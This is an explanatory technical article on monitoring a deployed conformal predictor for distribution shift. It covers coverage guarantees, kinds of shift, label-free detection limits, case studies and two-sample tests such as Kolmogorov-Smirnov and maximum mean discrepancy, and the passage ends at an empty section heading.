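# Detecting distribution shift under a deployed conformal predictor, and the limits of restoring its coverage

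## What a conformal predictor guarantees and how a shift breaks the guarantee

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns the output of a predictive model into a set of labels with a stated chance of containing the true one. For example, it can turn a single house price forecast into a range, or a single diagnosis into a shortlist of diseases. Vladimir Vovk and his colleagues pioneered the method in the 1990s. The stated chance, say 90%, holds even if the model is bad, and for data of any distribution, provided that new data resemble the data used to calibrate the predictor. This assumption tends to fail in deployment as patients get older, prices move, and sensors wear out, so the person running the predictor has to work out whether its sets still contain the true label 90% of the time.

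### Split conformal prediction, step by step

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, which keeps the data for training the model apart from the data for calibrating it. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give a recipe that comes to four steps:

1. Take a trained model f and choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that is large when the label y fits the model's prediction for the input x badly. In regression the usual choice is the absolute residual |y − f(x)|. In classification it can be one minus the probability that the model gives to y.
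2. Collect n labelled examples that played no part in training (the calibration set) and compute the score of each.
3. Sort these scores and take the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. Here α is the miss rate that the user will tolerate, and the brackets mean rounding up. The k-th smallest score is the score cutoff, q.
4. For a new input x, return every label y with s(x, y) ≤ q.

With absolute residuals, the last step gives the interval f(x) ± q. For n = 1000 and α = 0.1, the rank k is 901. At the same α, a finite cutoff requires at least nine calibration points. With eight points, k is 9 but there are only eight scores, so the cutoff is infinite and the result is an uninformative prediction set that contains every label.

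Coverage stays at 90% even when the model is poor, but the prediction sets can become too large to be useful. This is why so much of the practical work goes into choosing a good score.

### Why ranks are enough

A conformal predictor guarantees that its prediction set contains the true label of a new point with probability at least 1 − α. The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the joint distribution of the calibration points and the new point does not depend on their order. Independent draws from one distribution are the main case.

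Suppose we have 19 calibration scores and the score of one new point with its true label, with no ties. If every ordering of the 20 scores is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. For α = 0.1, the cutoff is the 18th smallest calibration score. The new score is at or below the cutoff exactly when it is among the lowest 18 of the 20, which has probability 18/20, or 90%. In general, with n calibration scores, the cutoff is the kth smallest, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. The chance is then k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α and at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). Ties can only raise this chance.

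This argument doesn't depend on the model or the shape of the data. It requires only that the new score be equally likely to have any rank, which can fail even without a distribution shift. If the calibration scores are computed on the training data, they are too small because the model has already fitted those points. An exercise in the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives a subtler case, in which keeping whichever of two trained models has the lower error on the calibration set voids the guarantee, even if the data are exchangeable.

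### The average guarantee and the calibration set in hand

The 90% discussed so far is marginal coverage, averaged over both new points and the calibration sets that could have been drawn. An operator draws only one calibration set, so they need to know the training-conditional coverage, which is the share of new points covered given that set.

For independent data with continuous scores, this quantity has an exact distribution. Let F(t) be the probability that a score is at most t. With the cutoff fixed at q, coverage on new points is F(q). Applying F to each calibration score turns the scores into n uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, so F(q) is the k-th smallest of these. It follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, with mean k/(n + 1) and variance k(n + 1 − k) / ((n + 1)²(n + 2)). *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) derives this result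 by treating the method as a version of Wilks' classical tolerance intervals, which predate conformal prediction.

For n = 1000 and α = 0.1, coverage follows a Beta(901, 100) distribution across calibration sets. Its mean is 90.01% and its standard deviation is 0.95 percentage points, so most calibration sets give coverage between 88% and 92%. Angelopoulos and Bates conclude that about 1000 calibration points are enough for most purposes. With 100 points, the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points, and an unlucky calibration set could give 84% coverage without any shift.

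Angelopoulos and colleagues also give a simple bound: the probability that a calibration set yields coverage below 1 − α by Δ or more is at most exp(−2nΔ²). The bound is fairly loose. For 1000 calibration points and a shortfall of two percentage points, it gives 45%, where the Beta distribution gives about 2%. Someone who wants at least 90% coverage from nine calibration sets in ten, and not merely on average, can use a slightly higher-ranked score as the threshold. For n = 1000, this is the 913th smallest score instead of the 901st.

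All of this requires independent draws. If the draws are only exchangeable, the marginal guarantee still holds, but the empirical quantiles of the calibration scores need not converge to the true quantiles as n grows. When they don't, no coverage guarantee is possible for a particular calibration set.

Operators also cannot observe training-conditional coverage directly. They estimate it from hits and misses on a finite number of labelled points, which adds noise. Angelopoulos and Bates give a formula that combines this noise with the variation due to the calibration set. With n = 1000 calibration points, the standard deviation of measured coverage is 1.3 percentage points on 1000 fresh points and 3.1 on 100. Measured coverage of 86% on 100 labelled points is therefore weak evidence of a problem.

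### Kinds of shift

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while the distribution of labels given inputs stays the same. For example, a hospital that built a model of recovery times on young patients may start to admit older ones, while patients of any given age recover as before. Coverage can fall even though the relation the model learned still holds. In an illustration from Angelopoulos and Bates, 90% of people belong to group A, whose labels the prediction sets always contain, and 10% to group B, whose labels they never contain, so marginal coverage is 90%. If group B grows to 30% of the inputs, coverage drops to 70%, even though the distribution of labels within each group is unchanged.

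A predictor with 90% coverage at every input would keep that coverage if the mix of inputs changed. But Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, with continuous inputs and real-valued labels, any procedure that guarantees such coverage for all distributions must return intervals of infinite expected length. Any useful distribution-free predictor therefore remains somewhat vulnerable to covariate shift.

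Concept shift is a change in the distribution of labels given inputs. For example, when interest rates rise, a house with the same floor area and postcode sells for less. Label shift is a change in how common each label is, while the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same. In January more of the patients in a waiting room have influenza, but influenza produces the same symptoms as in July. Label shift usually changes the distribution of labels given inputs too, because a cough in January is more likely to mean influenza, so it overlaps with concept shift as defined here. It is named separately because a repair can make use of the fact that only the label frequencies change, not the inputs that go with each label.

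Score shift is any change in the distribution of nonconformity scores, whatever the cause. Suppose a courier firm's arrival estimates miss by more minutes than they used to. New districts, roadworks or both could have caused the larger errors, and the scores would look the same in each case.

### Coverage depends only on the scores

Let G be the distribution function of the scores after the shift, as F was before it. A prediction set contains the true label exactly when that label's score is at most the cutoff q, so coverage was F(q) and is now G(q). *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) starts from this identity. The inputs, labels and model affect coverage after the shift only through their effect on G(q).

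A large shift can therefore leave coverage unchanged. For example, a temperature forecast might go from running two degrees too warm to running two degrees too cold, with the same symmetric scatter. The distribution of labels given inputs changes everywhere, but the distribution of absolute residuals stays the same, and so does coverage. Even if the score distribution changes, coverage is unaffected as long as the same fraction of scores falls above the cutoff.

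Covariate shift can lower or raise coverage. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) used 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. They fitted a linear regression on a quarter of the data, calibrated on another quarter and tested on the rest. To create a shift, they resampled the test points, favouring certain inputs and keeping each point's label. Over 5,000 random splits, average coverage was 90.2% on the original test points and 82.2% on the resampled ones. In a simulation in *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), label noise grows with the input x. Calibration inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while new inputs cluster at low values of x. With the cutoff unchanged at 2.51, coverage rose from 90.0% to 94.6% because the new labels were less noisy.

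In the second case, the predictions aren't unsafe, but the intervals are wider than necessary. Recalibrating on the new inputs would have given a cutoff of 2.13, so the intervals from the old cutoff are 18% wider than they need to be.

The coverage loss F(q) − G(q) can't exceed the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the two score distributions, which is the largest gap between their distribution functions at any score. In *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics*, Paul and Kuchibhotla (2026) state the result for marginal coverage. They show that with independent, continuous scores, split conformal prediction covers with probability at least 1 − α minus the distance. This holds because F(q), averaged over calibration sets, is at least 1 − α, and G(q) is never below F(q) by more than the distance. When a shift raises coverage, the same reasoning limits the increase.

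Earlier bounds multiplied the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event, by a factor close to two. Paul and Kuchibhotla construct a case where such a bound is uninformative. Their calibration scores sit at fixed, evenly spaced points between 0 and 1, and the new score is uniform on the same interval. The total variation distance is 1, its maximum, because one distribution is discrete and the other continuous, so the older bound allows coverage to be zero. Their own bound, with a cutoff near the 93rd percentile, shows that coverage falls short of 90% by at most 3/(2n).

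Measuring the distance between scores rather than raw data also helps. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, point out that scores may be far closer in distribution than the data. A score reduces an input and a label to one number, which can remove much of what changed.

However, the bound does not restore coverage. An operator doesn't know the distance without data from after the shift, and a larger calibration set does not reduce it. Paul and Kuchibhotla call the practical use of such corrected guarantees in conformal prediction debatable. The bound has a narrower use in monitoring, where it identifies a quantity that, if small, rules out a large loss of coverage.

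### A running example

Suppose that a regression model's residuals are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that the score is the absolute residual, and that the target coverage is 90%. With plenty of calibration data, the cutoff is 1.645, because 90% of the residuals lie within 1.645 of zero. If the standard deviation then rises to 1.5 and the operator, unaware of the change, keeps the old cutoff, that cutoff is only 1.645/1.5 = 1.097 standard deviations from zero, and coverage falls to 72.7%.

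The distance between the two score distributions is 0.194, and the widest gap between them occurs at a score of about 1.21. So the bound allows a loss of 19.4 percentage points, against an actual loss of 17.3. It comes this close because the cutoff happens to lie near the widest gap. For other targets the same shift does different damage:

| Target coverage | Cutoff | Coverage after the shift | Loss in points | Miss rate multiplied by |
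|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.282 | 60.7% | 19.3 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 1.645 | 72.7% | 17.3 | 2.7 |
| 95% | 1.960 | 80.9% | 14.1 | 3.8 |
| 99% | 2.576 | 91.4% | 7.6 | 8.6 |

The bound is 19.4 points in every row. A cautious target reduces the loss in points but makes the relative increase in misses much larger, and the relative increase matters more if each miss does serious harm.

Random variation in the calibration set has a small effect compared with the shift. With 1000 calibration scores, the cutoff varies by about 0.05 from one calibration set to the next, and coverage after the shift varies by about 1.3 points around 72.7%, so no plausible calibration set would have kept coverage at its target level.

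The 72.7% coverage in the example could have either of two causes, which call for different repairs. Noise may have grown at every input, which is concept shift. Or the inputs may have moved to a region where the noise already had a standard deviation of 1.5 and the calibration set had few points, which is covariate shift.

The operator has to notice that the distribution has shifted, often before any new labels arrive, and then judge whether the shift reduces coverage or only makes the intervals wider than necessary. If a repair is needed, the operator can use new labels, reweight the old calibration scores, or adjust the cutoff after each hit or miss, as adaptive conformal inference does. In the running example, the right cutoff is now 2.467, 1.5 times the old one. Someone still has to check the repaired cutoff against new labels, and with a hundred of them the estimate of coverage will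 be uncertain by several percentage points.

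## Choosing what to monitor: inputs, scores or coverage

An operator can monitor four things to detect a shift. Two are available as soon as the model makes a prediction: the inputs (or their embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a neural network turns them) and the model's outputs, such as its confidence or the size of its prediction sets. The other two require the true label: its nonconformity score and whether the prediction set contained it.

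| Signal | Cost | Available | Shifts that change it | Shifts that leave it unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs or embeddings | Storage and computing | At once | Covariate shift, harmful or not; usually label shift | Concept shift with the same inputs |
| Confidence, set size | Storage and computing | At once | Covariate shift to which the model responds | Concept shift with the same inputs; covariate shift under which the model stays as confident as before |
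| Nonconformity scores | One label per point | When the label arrives | Any score shift, harmful or not | Changes in the data that leave the scores distributed as before |
| Coverage record | One label per point, or a yes/no answer | When the label arrives | Any change in overall coverage | Score changes that don't cross the cutoff; losses in one group that gains in another offset |

### Two constructed cases

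In the running example, residuals have a standard deviation of 1 and the score cutoff is 1.645. Suppose the inputs move to an easy region that supplied only a handful of calibration points and where the standard deviation has always been 0.8. Any reasonable comparison of new inputs with old ones will raise an alarm within a few dozen observations. But coverage rises to 96.0%, because the cutoff is now 2.06 standard deviations from zero. An operator who switches the predictor off in response loses a working system whose only fault is intervals 25% wider than necessary.

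If the input distribution instead stays the same and the standard deviation rises to 1.5 at every input, coverage falls to 72.7%, but the input monitor cannot detect the change.

Labels can also change because people redefine them. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) gives the example of a model that predicts whether flu patients will recover or develop complications. If doctors begin to count more things as complications, the correct labels change even though the patients are the same.

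### Why no label-free test can detect the change in labels

New residuals could still have standard deviation 1 (the unchanged world) or have standard deviation 1.5 (the noisy world). The distribution of inputs is the same in both.

The operator has the trained model, the labelled calibration data and m new inputs without labels. A label-free test is any rule that turns these, perhaps with the help of random numbers, into "alarm" or "no alarm". The proof takes three steps:

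1. The model and the calibration data date from before the shift, so they have the same distribution in both worlds. The m new inputs, drawn independently of them, also have the same distribution in both worlds by construction.
2. Embeddings, confidences and prediction sets add nothing, because the model computes all of them from the inputs.
3. Everything that enters the test therefore has the same joint distribution in both worlds, and so the probability of an alarm is the same in both.

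So a test with a 5% false alarm rate detects the extra noise 5% of the time, which is no better than raising alarms at random. Collecting more inputs doesn't help, because the argument holds for any number of inputs m. Continuous monitoring doesn't help either, because the time of the alarm has the same distribution with or without the extra noise. If a monitor takes 10,000 inputs on average to raise a false alarm, it will also take 10,000 inputs on average to raise an alarm when the noise is present.

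Unlabelled data also can't limit how far coverage might have fallen. The prediction set for each input is known, but the true label is not. As long as no set is empty or contains every label, the new labels could all fall inside their sets or all fall outside, so coverage could be anything from 0% to 100%.

Several papers prove versions of this result. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) shows that unlabelled data identify an arbitrary classifier's accuracy after a shift only if the original distribution, the new inputs and assumptions about the shift together determine the new distribution of labels given inputs. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives an example in which no amount of labelled old data and unlabelled new data is enough to determine which of two features a learner should rely on. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction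 Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) extends the point to predictors with a separate cutoff for each class. If the labels of one class move from one region of the inputs to another, that class's scores can change while the unlabelled data stay the same.

An operator who assumes covariate shift or label shift may still be able to get a guarantee without labels, because either assumption limits how the distribution could have changed. But the operator has to pick the right assumption. Suppose 8% of a clinic's patients have influenza, and 90% of them cough, as do 30% of the other patients. A conformal predictor with a 90% target and coughing as its only input will return the set {no influenza} for everybody, which gives 92% coverage. Then the share of patients who cough rises from 35% to 60%.

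The same unlabelled data could come from covariate shift or label shift, but coverage would differ. If the clinic has only begun to advertise for people with coughs, the shift is a covariate shift. A cough indicates influenza as often as before, 13% of patients now have influenza, and coverage is 87%. If there is an epidemic, the shift is a label shift, half of the patients have influenza, and coverage is 50%.

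### Eight supply-chain tasks and one pandemic

Outside constructed cases, an input alarm may still be a useful hint that coverage has fallen. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, tested this on eight classification tasks from supply-chain records, such as predicting the payment terms of an order. Lee trained gradient-boosted trees (sums of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it) on records from before February 2020. Lee then calibrated on half of the records from February to July 2020 and tested on records from after July, repeating this with 50 random seeds per task. The calibration sets had at least 35,737 records, so chance variation in the cutoff was negligible.

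All eight tasks went through the same months of the COVID-19 pandemic, but the losses of coverage were very different:

| Task | Number of classes | Coverage before | Coverage after | Loss in points | Share of importance on top feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8% | 13.7% | 77.1 | 54.2% |
| Shipping conditions | 45 | 93.5% | 21.8% | 71.6 | 50.7% |
| Sales group | 459 | 83.6% | 12.4% | 71.2 | 47.3% |
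| Shipping point | 69 | 91.2% | 72.7% | 18.5 | 48.8% |
| Delivery terms (per item) | 13 | 95.0% | 83.7% | 11.3 | 28.9% |
| Plant | 35 | 92.0% | 81.4% | 10.6 | 23.9% |
| Delivery terms (per sale) | 13 | 95.5% | 87.0% | 8.5 | 23.7% |
| Sales office | 25 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1 | 42.6% |

When Lee ran the same procedure on records from 2018 and 2019, no task lost more than 2.0 points, so ordinary ageing does not explain the losses.

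Lee applied three standard tests for a shift in the inputs, and all three detected one on all eight tasks. One test used a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones, and it succeeded more than 99.9% of the time. The size of the test statistics was barely related to the loss of coverage, with rank correlations of at most 0.19. One of the tests was easy to trigger, because Lee counted a population stability index (a measure from credit scoring) above 0.002 as a shift, while the conventional threshold is 0.1. But a higher threshold would not have solved the problem, because the five sales tasks use the same six input fields. A test that compares only those fields must give the same result for all five, whether coverage fell by 77 points or not at all.

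### Can the model's structure predict the failure?

Lee proposes to identify vulnerable models before deployment by measuring how much they depend on one feature. SHAP values split a prediction into contributions from the input features, and the last column of the table gives the share of the total that falls on the most important one. Lee reasons that a model that depends on a single feature will fail when that feature changes. For shipping conditions and sales group, the main feature was the sales document number, and only 2% of all the numbers in the training and test records occurred in both. The sales office model depended mostly on the sales organisation, where the overlap was 61%, and it lost nothing.

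Across the eight tasks, the rank correlation between concentration and loss of coverage is 0.83 (p = 0.010). This is weak support for a general rule:

- The 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.30 to 1.00.
- The number of classes predicts the loss nearly as well, with a correlation of 0.74. When Lee adjusts each of the two for the other, neither is statistically significant.
- Lee compared five measures of concentration, and only the share of the top feature was significant. Correcting for five attempts raises its p-value to 0.05.
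- Lee's warning level, a concentration of 40%, comes from a gap in the values of these same eight tasks.

The result also depends on the software. With CatBoost, another gradient-boosting program, concentration on the shipping conditions task was even higher, at 53.7%, but coverage fell by only 1.1 points instead of 71.6. The correlation was 0.30 for random forests and 0.43 for neural networks, and neither was significant.

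Lee adds eight datasets from other fields, and the correlation over all 16 tasks is 0.85. Four of the new datasets are controls without a shift, so their coverage would probably have held at any concentration. Because all four happen to have low concentration, they strengthen the correlation without testing the explanation. Of the four datasets with a shift, two lost more than 15 points of coverage. The 40% rule flagged one of them (concentration 49.8%, loss 81.8 points) and missed the other (concentration 21.1%, average loss 15.9 points).

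Concentration is easy to compute before deployment, and a model that depends mainly on a document number deserves suspicion anyway. But eight tasks from one company's records are not enough evidence that a model with low concentration is safe.

### Turbofan engines and a winter air sensor

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) includes two analogues of the noisy world, one simulated and one measured in the field, both with a coverage target of 95%. In C-MAPSS, a NASA dataset of simulated turbofan engines, models learn to predict remaining life from engines with compressor faults, then predict it for a fleet that also has fan faults. In the Air Quality dataset, models learn to estimate carbon monoxide from a cheap sensor on an Italian street, using data from March to November 2004, then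 estimate it through the following winter. Cold weather and sensor ageing change how the sensor's readings relate to the gas, but on any single input, at most 1.6% of the later readings fall outside the earlier range.

Average coverage on these two datasets was 81% across the 11 methods that always return an interval. On Air Quality, it ranged from 71% to 92% across methods. Lawal and colleagues followed one run month by month and found that a conformal method covered at least 93% of held-out readings from before December, but between 86% and 93% from December to March. Coverage fell when the season changed, so checks on the autumn data did not show the drop.

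Lawal and colleagues conclude that detecting this kind of shift requires labels. The proof above shows that they are right when the shift leaves the inputs unchanged. In their own datasets, though, a weighted conformal method in the benchmark abstained on 37% of the engine points and 68% of the winter points, which suggests that many of the new inputs looked unlike the calibration inputs. An input monitor might well have raised an alarm in December, but it would do the same every winter, whether or not the sensor had aged.

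The benchmark also supports monitoring inputs. In five other datasets, the new data lay entirely beyond the training range of one important input, such as concrete older than any in the training data. Coverage on these five averaged 46%, far worse than on the two conditional shifts, and a simple range check would have detected every case.

### Confidence and set size

The model's outputs change only if the model responds to the change in inputs, which can be an advantage. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) illustrates how the same shift in the data can have opposite effects depending on the model, and criticises detectors that leave the model out. It proposes a detector meant to track changes in the labels without labelled samples. By the proof above, any such detector can work only when the inputs change along with the labels.

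Outputs can also become more confident under a harmful shift. Lee found that the average entropy of the predictions (a measure of the model's uncertainty) fell in the three supply-chain tasks that lost more than 70 points and rose in the four milder cases with data. An operator watching only for rising uncertainty would have noticed the mild cases and missed the severe ones. An alarm for changes in either direction would do better, but it would also fire for harmless changes.

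In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) developed five classifiers for chronic kidney disease on 400 patients from a hospital in Vellore, India, using 60 of them to calibrate the prediction sets. Eniolade then applied the classifiers to 97 patients from a hospital in Boston. The target coverage was 90%. Actual coverage was between 80% and 98% on held-out patients from Vellore and between 21% and 25% in Boston.

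Logistic regression returned exactly one diagnosis for every patient in Boston, up from 93% of patients in Vellore, so judged by set size, its predictions looked more certain. Its coverage in Boston was 23.7%, the same as it would get by labeling every patient as ill, because 23.7% of patients there had the disease. Set size gave a clear warning only for XGBoost, a gradient-boosting program, with 53% of its sets empty in Boston compared with 3% in Vellore.

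Eniolade makes clear that these figures are not estimates of how such models would do in a real clinic. The Boston patients come from a small demonstration dataset, and 23.7% of them had the disease, compared with 62.5% in Vellore. Seven of the 24 input features were missing from the Boston data, and Eniolade filled them with typical values from Vellore. An input monitor would therefore have detected the shift, because those seven columns never varied.

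### Scores or the coverage record

Once labels arrive, the operator can check directly whether coverage has held. Monitoring coverage also avoids flagging shifts that do no harm. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) added fog at three strengths to photographs and monitored how often a set-valued predictor with a 90% coverage target missed the true label. They treated a five-point loss of coverage as significant. Only the thickest fog was consistently harmful by this standard, though all three strengths altered the photographs.

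Scores contain more information per label than the coverage record of hits and misses, because they show how far each label was from the cutoff as well as on which side. The average log-likelihood ratio measures how fast evidence for the new distribution builds up. In the running example, it is 0.22 per label for scores and 0.12 for the coverage record, so reaching odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the shift takes about 21 labels with scores and 39 with the coverage record. Real monitors need more labels, because these figures assume that the operator knows both distributions, but the figures give a fair idea of how much information the operator loses by keeping only the coverage record.

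The extra sensitivity also produces alarms when coverage hasn't fallen. Lee compared whole score distributions before and after the shift, and the test raised an alarm on all eight tasks. The largest Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, 0.994 out of a possible 1, was on the sales office task, where coverage didn't fall. Nearly all of that task's scores were close to 1 in both periods, but the distance depends only on the order of the scores, so even tiny differences between them can produce a large distance. A large distance therefore doesn't imply a large loss of coverage. Podkopaev and Ramdas found something similar when they used scores to test for any change at all. Their results looked much the same under a slow harmless drift and a slow harmful one.

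Storing the scores makes sense even if the alarm uses only hits and misses. The operator can use them to work out what coverage any other cutoff would have given, which recalibration requires. The scores can't be recovered from a record of hits and misses, though sometimes that record is all the operator has, for example when a customer reports only whether a parcel came within the promised window.

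Both signals share two weaknesses. First, an average can hide poor coverage in some groups. In the engineering benchmark, under a milder shift where old and new inputs overlapped, split conformal prediction covered 89% of points on average but 79% in the worst group. Second, the labelled points may not be typical. If a hospital orders a biopsy only when a scan looks alarming, only patients with alarming scans get labelled, and coverage among the others could be quite different. Labelling a random sample avoids this.

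### Which signal to use

The choice of what to monitor depends on how many labels arrive and how many predictions the operator is willing to issue before detecting a problem. If the operator issues 200 predictions a day and each label arrives 30 days after its prediction, 6,000 predictions go out after a shift before the first post-shift label arrives.

If most predictions get a label within an acceptable time, the alarm should be based on observed coverage, split by group where the groups are large enough. Scores are worth storing for recalibration, and inputs help explain an alarm.

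If labels arrive quickly but number only a few dozen a month, scores are the better signal, since monitoring coverage takes nearly twice as many labels to give the same evidence. The operator should choose at random which points to label, and check that a change in the scores affects those near the cutoff before acting on it.

If labels arrive late but can be bought, the operator can use input and output monitors to decide when to buy them. An alarm then prompts urgent labelling of a small random sample of recent cases before any repair. With 20 labels, a rule that reacts to five or more misses gives a false alarm 4% of the time at 90% coverage and detects the fall to 72.7% about two times in three. With 50 labels and a threshold of ten misses, it gives a false alarm 2.5% of the time and detects the fall nine times in ten. Because concept shift may never trigger an input alarm, the operator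 should also buy a sample at regular intervals, even when there is no alarm.

If no labels ever arrive, the operator can monitor only the inputs and the predictor's outputs. Inputs outside the range of the calibration data can justify withdrawing the predictor. Without labels, any estimate of current coverage depends on an assumption about the shift, and the operator should state that assumption next to the estimate.

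## Comparing a recent window with the calibration data

The operator needs a rule for deciding whether recent values of any monitored signal differ from the calibration data by more than chance. The standard tool is a two-sample test. It reduces the difference between two samples to one number, the statistic, and compares it with its null distribution, which is the statistic's distribution when both samples come from the same source. One sample is the calibration data, and the other is usually a sliding window of the last m observations.

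### Kolmogorov-Smirnov on scores

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic D compares the n calibration scores with the m scores in the window. It is the largest gap, over all possible scores s, between the share of calibration scores at or below s and the share of window scores at or below s. D estimates the same distance that limits how much a shift can reduce coverage.

If nothing has changed and there are no ties, every way of interleaving the two samples is equally likely. D depends only on the interleaving, so its null distribution is the same for every model and dataset. In large samples, the chance that D exceeds λ√(1/n + 1/m) is about 2·exp(−2λ²), which is 5% at λ = 1.36. With 1000 calibration scores and a window of 100, the alarm level for a single test at 5% is 0.142.

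In the running example, the true gap is 0.194, at a score of about 1.21. In a window of 100 new scores, the observed gap at that one score exceeds 0.142 about 84% of the time, so the test detects the shift at least that often.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test responds to any change in the distribution of scores, whether in location, spread or shape, but it is less sensitive to any particular change than a test designed for that change. With only 50 new scores, the alarm level rises to 0.197, a gap of almost 20 percentage points. The rule of ten misses in 50 needs an excess of only ten points over the expected miss rate, and in the running example it is the stronger test. Scores contain more information per label than hits and misses, but the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test loses some of that advantage by also testing for changes that didn't happen.

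The test is also less sensitive near the cutoff, where a shift matters most for coverage. Chance variation is largest in the middle of the distribution, and a single alarm level has to allow for that much variation everywhere, including at the 90th percentile, where the cutoff lies. If a tenth of the scores move from just below the cutoff to just above it, the miss rate doubles from 10% to 20%, but the largest gap is only 0.10. The window would need about 230 scores before a gap of that size even reached the alarm level.

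### Maximum mean discrepancy on embeddings

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test handles one number per observation, while an embedding has hundreds. One can test each of the K coordinates separately and raise an alarm if any p-value is below α/K (the Bonferroni correction). But this misses changes in how coordinates vary together. For example, two independent coordinates can become correlated while each keeps the same distribution.

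Maximum mean discrepancy compares whole embeddings. It uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two points are. The usual choice is k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The squared discrepancy is the average similarity between pairs of calibration points, plus the average similarity between pairs of recent points, minus twice the average similarity between a calibration point and a recent one. If these averages are 0.60, 0.58 and 0.52, the result is 0.60 + 0.58 − 1.04 = 0.14. Without a shift, all three averages have the same expected value, so the estimate is zero on average.

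Here the null distribution depends on the data, so the operator builds it by permutation:

1. Pool the old and new embeddings.
2. Divide the pool at random into groups of the original sizes and recompute the statistic.
3. Repeat this, say, 999 times.
4. Count how many of the 999 values are at least as large as the observed one, add one, and divide by 1000. This is the p-value.

If 12 of the shuffled values are at least as large as the observed value, the p-value is 0.013. If old and new points are exchangeable, the procedure is valid for any sample size, by the same rank argument as conformal prediction.

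With the kernel above, the true discrepancy is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so with enough data the test can detect any change in the embeddings. How much data it needs depends on the scale σ. It needs more when σ is so small that no two points count as similar, or so large that all of them do. A common rule sets σ from the median distance between points. The test also loses power as the number of dimensions grows, and it cannot detect concept shift that leaves the input distribution unchanged.

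### A classifier trained to tell old from new

In the third test, the operator labels calibration inputs "old" and window inputs "new", and trains a classifier to tell them apart. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) train it on half of each group and count its correct predictions on the other half. With equal numbers of old and new points and no shift, the classifier does no better than chance, so the number of correct predictions among N held-out points follows a binomial distribution with success probability one half. When N = 100, the classifier gets 59 or more right by chance 4.4% of the time.

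Testing the classifier on the held-out half is essential. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) randomly split text embeddings from a single source into two groups, so there was no shift to find. A classifier separated the groups with 94% accuracy on its training data but did no better than chance on held-out data.

The test can detect only the differences that the classifier can learn from its data. The highest possible accuracy is one half plus half the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. In the running example, this distance is also 0.194, so even the best possible classifier of scores would be right only 59.7% of the time. With 100 new scores, half of them used for training, it would get at least 59 out of 100 right about six times in ten.

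The classifier does better on rich inputs such as images, where it can find differences that nobody thought to look for. It also ranks the new points by how unlike the old ones they are, which gives the operator examples to inspect. The operator should first remove timestamps, serial numbers and similar fields, because they let the classifier tell new points from old almost perfectly even when the rest of the data is unchanged.

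### Detection rates on images

Rabanser and colleagues compared the three tests on two sets of small images, handwritten digits (MNIST) and everyday objects (CIFAR-10). They added noise, rotated and zoomed the images, removed examples of one class and made several other changes, then tested at the 5% level without using labels. These are the average detection rates over all the shifts:

| Test | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
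|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov on each class probability | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy on autoencoder features | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Old-versus-new classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test used the probabilities that an existing image classifier gave to the ten classes. The autoencoder, a network that compresses its input, was untrained. Detection rates varied widely between shifts, which the averages don't show. With 100 images, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detected large shifts 82% of the time and small ones 14% of the time. When a shift affected only a tenth of the images, the detection rate was 25% with 100 images and 66% with 10,000.

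Rabanser and colleagues also tested the standard split of MNIST into training and test images, which most people treat as random. They found that the sixes in the test set look more open and upright than those in the training set. The p-value for the sixes was about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, but their check on the classifier's accuracy indicated that the shift was harmless.

On larger photographs, Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, measured how often a detector gave a shifted window a higher value than an unshifted one. For one common network, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on class probabilities did so 87% of the time with 50 images and almost always with 1,000. Maximum mean discrepancy on embeddings also did so 87% of the time with 50 images, but this fell to 83% with 1,000. The computation it requires grows with the square of the sample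 size, so they limited it to 1,000 reference images, which may have lowered its results.

Their own detector stores ten confidence levels and counts how many images in the window have confidence above each. It got 95% with 50 images. Its running time doesn't depend on the size of the reference set, whereas the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, run on a thousand class probabilities per image, took 97 seconds per window with a million reference points. An operator who tests a single nonconformity score can avoid this delay by sorting the calibration scores once.

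### Why a test that is valid once fails when repeated

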